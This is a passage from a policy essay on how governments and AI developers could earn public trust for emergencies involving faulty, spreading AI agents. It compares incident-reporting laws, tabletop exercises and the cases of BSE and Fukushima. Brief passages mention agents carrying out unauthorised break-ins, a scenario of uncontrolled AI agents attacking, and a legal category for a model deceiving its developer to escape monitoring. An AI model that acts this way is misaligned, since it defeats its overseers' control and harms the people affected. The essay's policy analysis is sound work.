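The table assumes that customers accept the shutdown and wait. If developers switch off 70 per cent of agents, nobody else complies, and one in ten of the customers who lose an agent installs a downloadable one that is vulnerable to the same fault, only 63 per cent of agents are off. Each faulty agent then affects 1.11 others, so the outbreak grows. Agents on users' own machines might also interact mostly with one another, in which case about two thirds of them would have to be switched off as well to stop the outbreak.

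Companies would also have to keep their agents off for three days while customers complained and politicians asked who had authorised the shutdown. They would then have to persuade people that the agents were safe, which they could not do by controlling servers. The argument is strongest for the first few hours, when a few engineers could achieve more than any public appeal.

Companies also need to trust one another and the government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which groups played the US president's senior security advisers during a huge cyberattack. All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could do so alone. They would have needed help from the companies that built and ran the machines, some of them probably abroad.

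### What the emergency plans cover

Published proposals for AI emergencies mostly cover how officials would learn of a danger and who would decide what to do. Their recommendations include much less about who would speak to the public or why the public would believe that person.

In the RAND exercises, an attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players had to advise the president before anyone knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, investigators traced it to AI agents that nobody controlled. The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a clash over Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once. They could hardly do both, so wrongly blaming China could make an enemy of a country whose help they needed. All four groups thought a private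 channel to Beijing, set up in advance, would be valuable.

Only two of the groups discussed how the public would respond. They agreed that they would need effective messages but disagreed about what to ask people to do. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. Smith and colleagues report that the 50 players were current or former US officials and research analysts, so the exercises show what such people would want, but not whether an AI company or the Chinese government would cooperate.

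Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, expect the president and senior security advisers to make the main decisions, but worry that a warning would never reach these leaders. A junior official might receive an alarming report and not know whom to tell, or a senior one might dismiss it for lack of background knowledge. Their remedies include regular government interviews with AI companies' staff, an expert hotline and an office that prepares plans and runs drills. None of their ten recommendations covers how to address the public. They also hoped to strengthen the reporting rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

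In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), the think tank CNAS proposes making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, the government's lead agency for AI risks. CNAS expects voluntary information sharing by companies to prove inadequate as they come to have more to lose from openness. It treats public trust mainly as something that good preparation will sustain, arguing that a well-rehearsed response would keep a setback from causing a panic that could hold back American AI for years. That may be true of a second emergency, but in the first the public would have no past response to judge by, and few people would know that the drills had taken place.

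In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes that more damaging measures require approval from higher officials. Only the highest political authority could order the shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, while some less drastic measures would start automatically. Gruetzemacher calls international coordination essential but acknowledges that the framework does not specify how to achieve it.

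China has gone further in making AI part of its ordinary emergency system. Zhang and colleagues report that its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Separate guidelines, issued that September, sort incidents into four levels of severity and tell companies offering generative AI how to prepare for, detect, respond to and recover from them. Assigning responsibilities in advance could save time in deciding who acts, but officials would still depend on companies to be candid and report faults promptly. Zhang and colleagues also note that China's current AI rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes.

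### What companies must report, and when

Developers' legal deadlines for reporting incidents vary. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the European Union, a Code of Practice sets deadlines for its signatories. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they meet the EU AI Act's binding duties in some other way.

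| Rules | Main deadline | Deadline for urgent cases |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; other periods for other harms | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

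The longer deadlines suit an investigation better than an emergency. If each faulty agent passed the fault to three others the day after acquiring it, one faulty agent would lead to 9 new ones on the second day and 243 on the fifth. By the fifteenth day there would be more than 14 million, if that many agents existed.

A developer in California might not have to report the agent fault. The law requires reports of loss of control over a model, or theft of a model, only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model. Only one category requires no actual harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows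 a greater risk of catastrophe. A fault that garbles stock orders would fit none of these categories until it hurt someone or caused enormous losses. New York uses nearly the same definitions.

Both laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so neither requires a report about a model with equally dangerous abilities that was trained with less computing power. California encourages developers covered by its law to report incidents with their smaller models, but that leaves out companies that have never begun training a model above the threshold.

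California keeps the reports confidential. Its Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, and must publish an anonymised summary each year from January 2027. Secrecy probably makes companies more willing to report. But rival developers and foreign governments aren't on the list of recipients, and they would need the information within hours in the agent fault.

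Rival AI developers share some information voluntarily. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have agreed to exchange information about risks and safety. No Chinese developer is a member. Companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary promises. Twenty companies from several countries promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and Zhang and colleagues report that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories they checked, have not done so.

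### The price of candour

A company deciding whether to report a failure will look at what happened to others that did. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed break-ins by their agents, and the European Commission is now reportedly planning to investigate both. Under the Code of Practice, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't prevent a regulator from investigating the facts in the report.

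The possible penalties also give companies a reason to stay silent. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million. In California, the maximum fine for failing to report an incident is $1 million. A company that cared only about money might risk the smaller fine to avoid revealing something that could lead to the larger one.

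The Commission has good reason to investigate companies even when they report their own failures. If it ignored break-ins at uninvolved organisations, it would lose credibility, and companies could escape scrutiny for anything by disclosing it first. It could still encourage companies to be open by penalising concealment much more heavily than the failures they report. Whether it will do so should become clearer if the investigations go ahead.

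Distrust between the United States and China also gives AI companies a reason to withhold safety warnings from each other. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reports that Chinese officials had defended the practice in July as a standard technique. Suppose the agent fault began in an American model and then appeared in a Chinese one. The shared fault could suggest that the Chinese developer had copied the American model, so reporting it might look like admitting to that. The American developer might hesitate to send technical details to a company it suspected of copying. No evidence yet shows that the accusations have stopped anyone from sharing a safety warning.

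Governments have faced similar incentives when reporting outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO can also follow up unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them. According to its timeline, the WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked China for information the next day and received some on 3 January. The WHO would have started later if it had needed to wait for a formal notification.

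South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days Britain, the United States and the European Union had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill at detecting new variants. The comparison with AI companies is imperfect, because South Africa had not created the variant, whereas the developers' own models carried out the break-ins. A developer may deserve a penalty, but the penalty can still make the next developer slower to report an incident.

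### What can stand in for trust

Companies and governments that distrust one another can agree in advance on the conditions under which everyone must act. Stock markets already work this way. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, falling share prices triggered four automatic pauses in trading on American exchanges, so nobody had to persuade traders to stop. Gruetzemacher recommends similar triggers for AI accidents that develop faster than people can respond, but generally advises against them for the most drastic measures because a false alarm would do too much damage.

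AI developers have no such common trigger. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. For the agent fault, a rule could require all developers to suspend their agents for 24 hours once independent testers find the same spreading fault in two companies' products. Because the rule would bind everyone, no company would have to wonder whether its rivals would follow. A promise a company makes alone is easier to abandon. Anthropic, for example, cited the difficulty of acting without its competitors when it dropped its commitment to pause.

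International bodies could agree on their own triggers for crisis procedures. Chatham House points out that such triggers can let them act without waiting for governments to reach a consensus. It suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and that a United Nations office could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents.

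A trigger depends on reliable people to decide whether its conditions have been met. Wasil and colleagues propose placing government auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. They could confirm a fault within hours because they would already know the systems and have access to the records, whereas an annual audit would come too late. But auditors might grow too close to the companies, and the companies would worry about their secrets. Rotating the auditors and limiting what they can take away would help with both problems.

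Verification between governments is harder because neither side would easily accept the other's inspectors. A more modest arrangement would let American and Chinese specialists examine the same evidence about a fault and report their findings separately. They would need to agree on terms and methods beforehand.

Legal protection for employees who report dangers can bring out information that a company would rather keep private. California bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send the person who reported monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Such protection would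 have been useful to someone in Kokotajlo's position, who risked a family fortune to speak freely.

But the law's special protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who notices the agent fault while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The special protection also requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is catastrophic or that the company has broken the law. In the first hours of an emergency, an employee may have only a few strange records and a suspicion. Protecting honest reports that turn out to be wrong would bring the regulator more false alarms, but the regulator could check them privately before warning anyone.

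## Rebuilding credibility before an emergency

An AI developer that wants people to believe its warnings can work on its publicity or its conduct, but the British philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks only conduct is worth the effort. *What we don't understand about trust* (O'Neill, 2013) argues that sensible people want to trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who don't, rather than simply wanting more trust.

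### Deserved trust and deserved distrust

An institution can work on being trustworthy, but it cannot produce trust at will, because trust is how other people respond. O'Neill sums up the order as "trustworthiness before trust" in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at Britain's Parliament.

Most people can't judge an expert's competence directly. O'Neill argues that institutions should therefore offer evidence that ordinary people can use, and should make themselves partly vulnerable to the public. In her talk, she gives the example of a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop loses money if its socks are bad, so customers can buy them without knowing anything about knitting.

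The earlier example of warnings about AI agents shows that undeserved trust could be costly. Out of 1,000 possible faults, the alarmist developer warned about 425, and 45 of those warnings were correct. If an advertising campaign persuaded the shopkeeper to obey them all, switching off 425 times would cost $425,000 and prevent only $225,000 in losses, leaving the shopkeeper $200,000 worse off. Obeying the careful developer's 140 warnings would cost $140,000 and prevent the same $225,000 in losses, so a shopkeeper who distrusted that developer would miss a saving of $85,000.

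Distrust of AI companies can also protect people who never hear a warning, because it creates pressure for outside checks. Britain and Japan both replaced discredited regulators after disasters, and they would have had less reason to do so if the public had still trusted the old ones. Most Americans want independent safety standards for AI companies. If the public trusted the companies more, politicians might let developers inspect themselves. On this view, a campaign to raise trust in AI companies could remove the pressure that makes them safer.

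That is a good argument against trusting companies to regulate themselves, but it doesn't settle whom to believe in an emergency. Outside checks take years to build, and a fault in AI agents could spread in hours. Somebody will have to announce the danger, and people will need a good reason to believe them. If a regulator or an independent tester gave the warning, the public could act on it while still doubting developers' assurances that their products are safe.

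### Apology and denial

Institutions that have lost trust usually apologise or deny the accusation. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) compared the two responses in an experiment with 200 students, most of them on graduate business courses. The students watched a filmed interview with an accountant whose former colleagues said she had understated a client's income on a tax return. Some heard that she hadn't known the tax rules, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

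An apology generally worked better when the job applicant was accused of ignorance, and a denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. This pattern appeared in how honest the students thought she was, whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that people treat one mistake as weak evidence of incompetence, because skilled people have bad days. But most people assume that an honest person never cheats, so admitting to cheating once is very damaging.

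In a second experiment, 444 students also learned whether an official investigation had found her guilty or innocent. Apologies worked better than denials after proof of guilt, and worse after proof of innocence. But when the investigation found that she had cheated deliberately, students rated her almost no lower on most measures, including honesty, for having lied about it. Kim and colleagues call this irrational. It could encourage dishonest companies to lie, which is a reason to let investigators impose penalties that public opinion would not.

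Neither response fully restored trust in the accountant. Students trusted her more after she answered the accusation than people in a pilot study had immediately after it was made, but generally less than before it.

The advice to apologise for incompetence has fairly good support. Maliqi and Lalot (2025), in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, tested 204 employees in Switzerland using a similar interview, in which the candidate was accused of incompetence. An apology again worked better than a denial, and its advantage lasted after participants learned something good about the candidate.

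The evidence on dishonesty in companies is mixed. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) gave 282 people, mostly Swedes, news reports about a fictional energy company accused of bribing foreign officials. When the evidence was weak, the company's integrity scored 3.59 out of 7 after a denial and 2.44 after an apology. When the report described hidden-camera footage of a bribe, the scores were 3.16 and 2.43. However, participants didn't find the footage conclusive, and they answered straight after reading, before any trial could expose a lie. Even the highest score was below the midpoint of the scale, so participants still distrusted the company after a denial, though less than after an apology.

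Hornsey, Chapman and colleagues (2024), in *Corporate apologies are effective because reform signals are weighted more heavily*, conclude that apologies work because people care more about the promise of reform than about the admission of guilt. DCU Business School's *Five Key Steps for Restoring Trust in the Public Sector* warns that people can treat a denial as a second offence. It recommends explaining why a failure happened as well as what happened, so that people can judge whether to expect another.

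The safest lesson for AI developers is to deny only what is false, and to follow any apology with a change that outsiders can see. The break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026 were partly failures of competence, and an apology with a full account of the cause can help to repair the trust lost through such failures. A broken promise raises doubts about honesty, which an apology is less likely to remove. Developers also can't decide whether the public sees a failure as one of competence or of honesty. In Kim's experiments, the faulty tax return was the same in every version, and only the explanation of it differed.

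*Repairing Trust in Organizations and Institutions* (Bachmann, Gillespie and Priem, 2015) identifies six ways to restore trust and concludes that none is enough alone. The experiments followed people for minutes or hours, so evidence of what works over years has to come from institutions that tried to restore trust.

### Britain after mad cow disease

Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", in British cattle in 1986. For ten years ministers reassured the public that beef was safe. The ministry responsible for food safety was also responsible for farmers' prosperity. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people.

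Trust was very low by then. The campaigner Pudephatt (1996) cited a September poll in which three in four people did not trust ministers or their advisory committees to tell the truth about British beef. In another poll, people trusted the government less than any other source of advice, including the food industry. Farmers Weekly's *Government not trusted on food safety* (1999) describes a survey for the Cabinet Office that year in which most people still did not trust the government to tell the truth about food safety, although 86 per cent had confidence in the food they ate.

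The Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000, operates at arm's length from ministers and can publish advice without their agreement. The law also requires it to make its decisions and the information behind them accessible to the public. Krebs (2005), its first chairman, wrote that the board had discussed and decided every question of food policy in public. Between 50 and 100 people usually came to watch, and 1,800 more followed one meeting online. When scientists could not say whether BSE had infected sheep, the agency admitted the uncertainty. After five years it commissioned an independent review of its own work and accepted all 22 recommendations.

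Confidence in the agency's role in protecting health rose from 50 per cent in 2000 to 60 per cent in 2002, according to the National Audit Office's *Improving Service Delivery* (2003). The share who were "not very confident" fell only from 11 to 10 per cent, while the share who had heard of the agency rose from 58 to 76 per cent. The agency seems to have won over more people who had no opinion than people who distrusted it. Its openness also had not convinced most people that it was independent. Only a third thought its information was independent and unbiased, and 28 per cent thought it reflected the government's views.

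Fading fear of BSE might explain part of the rise in confidence, but it does not seem to have been the main cause. FeedNavigator's *Is food safety less of a worry now?* (2003) reports that concern about BSE fell from 61 to 45 per cent over the same two years. Concern kept falling afterwards, but confidence barely rose. Atkinson's *Quarterly public attitudes tracker* (2010) reports that by March 2010 only 16 per cent were concerned about BSE and 63 per cent were confident in the agency. The surveys used different methods, so the comparison is rough.

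The Food Standards Agency is still widely trusted. In 2025, 79 per cent of people who knew something about the agency trusted it to do its job, according to its *Food and You 2 Wave 11 key findings*. That figure excludes people who knew nothing about the agency, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figures. Trust had dipped a few years before and then recovered.

This is the better of the two examples of rebuilding trust, although nobody asked the same survey question before and after the agency opened. The government created the agency four years after its admission, and public trust rose ten points over the next two years. In six cases that the National Audit Office examined, however, the agency took between 17 days and ten months to respond after identifying a problem, partly because it had to commission new tests. An AI regulator could copy the agency's openness, but to respond faster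 it would need testers already at work.

### Japan after Fukushima

Before the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. In its 2012 survey of well-educated adults, the public relations firm Edelman found that trust in Japan's government had fallen from 51 to 25 per cent in a year, and trust in energy companies from 75 to 29 per cent.

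Japan replaced its nuclear safety agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. Its five commissioners need parliament's approval, and it broadcasts their meetings online. The authority wrote stricter standards and required every reactor to meet them before restarting, so Japan had no reactors running for almost two years, until August 2015.

Public acceptance of nuclear power took much longer to return. In February 2023 an *Asahi Shimbun* poll found 51 per cent in favour of restarting reactors and 42 per cent against, the first time since the accident that supporters had outnumbered opponents in the newspaper's polls. But energy prices had jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine, so some of that support may have reflected a wish for cheaper electricity rather than trust in the regulator. Local courts had also ordered some reactors to stay shut after the authority approved them,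 though higher courts later lifted several of those orders.

The authority's independence also came into question. In late 2022 it emerged that its officials had held private talks with the ministry that promotes nuclear power about longer operating lives for reactors. The following February the commissioners, who usually seek consensus, approved the new rules by four votes to one.

These polls show that opposition to nuclear power has weakened, but they don't show that people now believe the regulator. The regulator was designed much like Britain's food agency, so the design alone does not guarantee that trust will recover. Japan's task was harder than Britain's in some ways, because thousands of people could not return home for years and approving a restart meant vouching for companies that the public had learned to distrust. An AI regulator that declared a developer's repaired agents safe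 would be in much the same position.

### What developers and regulators could do

The costs and times in this table are rough judgments, based partly on the British and Australian experience.

| Measure | Cost | Time needed | Evidence | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the advice behind decisions | Low; some risk of exposing dangerous details | Months to agree rules | Moderate; Britain's food agency and Australia's inquiry | Advice appears only after the decision has expired |
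| Report one's own failures | Investigations, fines, lost customers | Days for a report, years for a reputation | Moderate for failures of competence, weak for dishonesty | Victims or journalists reveal failures first |
| Keep commitments, or say in advance when they may change | Lost sales when a promise becomes inconvenient | At least one costly test | Indirect | The company rewrites the conditions once they apply |
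| Independent audits | Fees, staff time and access to secrets | One to three years | Good for honest reporting if the company doesn't choose the auditor; untested for public trust in AI | Every company passes, or auditors who find faults lose work |
| A regulator protected from political change | Tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Two to six years | Moderate; worked in Britain, unclear in Japan | Ministers clear its statements, or trust in it splits by party |

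Australia's COVID-19 inquiry recommended that governments agree, within 12 to 18 months, on principles for releasing emergency advice. Agreeing beforehand avoids arguing over each document during a crisis. If advice about an AI fault would explain how to trigger it, a regulator could publish a summary immediately and the full text after the fault is fixed. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the full text on the first day, as Anthropic did with software flaws, would let anyone check later that the text had not changed.

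Self-reporting and promises are easier to start than to keep up. A developer can make a promise easier to keep by stating its limits. For example, it could promise to keep faulty agents off until an outside tester clears the repair, and to give 30 days' public notice before changing that policy. Customers would then know what they could rely on. But a promise with so many exceptions that it never constrains the developer would protect no one and give no evidence of the developer's commitment.

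The law that Illinois passed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. Audits can fail when companies choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with pollution audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors reported many plants as just within the legal limit when their true emissions were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported far more honestly and the plants polluted less. AI audits need similar rules. They should also end in a short public finding, because O'Neill doubts that elaborate accountability systems help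 people decide whom to trust.

A protected regulator is the most expensive measure. Britain's food agency employed 667 people and spent about £97 million in 2001–02, and its budget has recently been about £140 million a year. The health secretary appoints its board together with the Welsh and Northern Irish governments, so no single government chooses the whole board. The American CDC, which lost trust again after its leadership changed in 2025, has no comparable board between its scientists and the health secretary. But protecting honest officials from removal also makes incompetent ones harder to remove, so the regulator also needs outside reviews and fixed terms.

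Australia's Centre for Disease Control shows how long it can take to set up a new body. The prime minister's *Release of the Covid-19 Inquiry Report*, a statement from October 2024, promised the centre, which was one of the inquiry's main recommendations. It became an independent agency on 1 January 2026, with A$251.7 million in funding over four years. An interim version had operated inside the health department since January 2024, so the whole process took at least two years. The inquiry hoped that a trusted, authoritative source of information would improve trust, but it is too early to tell whether the centre will do so.

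### One year or ten

The best order of work depends on when the emergency comes. This ranking is a judgment from the evidence above.

| Priority | Emergency in one year | Emergency in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give outside testers access now, with the right to publish | Create a protected regulator with its own testers |
| 2 | Agree on rules for publishing advice | Require audits by auditors the companies don't choose |
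| 3 | Report failures and their causes | Keep commitments through at least one costly test |
| 4 | Make a few narrow promises and keep them | Report failures and their causes |
| 5 | Begin work on a protected regulator | Write the duty to publish advice into law |

With only one year to prepare, there would be no time to build a new institution, and the first audits in Illinois would come too late. Developers and governments would have to rely on people who already have credibility. Outside testers should be the first priority because they can check a company's warning regardless of what the public thinks of the company, provided that their contracts let them disagree with it publicly. Existing agencies should choose a career scientist as their spokesperson, since Americans have more confidence in career scientists than in political leaders. Publicity campaigns claiming that AI companies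 are trustworthy should wait, because a year is too short to justify that claim.

If the emergency is ten years away, the regulator comes first because it takes longest to establish. If a legislature began in 2027 and moved at Britain's pace, the agency would open around 2031 and might have gained some public confidence by 2033, about three years before an emergency in late 2036. If the legislature waited until 2031 to begin, the emergency could arrive while the agency was still new to the public. The duty to publish comes last only because the same law could create it.

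Over ten years, the regulator could also build a public record that anyone could use to check how accurate its warnings had been. It could publish a probability with each warning about a smaller fault, then report whether the fault proved dangerous. If it gave 100 faults a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous, about 30 should turn out to be. If 60 did, the regulator would have understated the danger, and if only 5 did, it would have overstated it.
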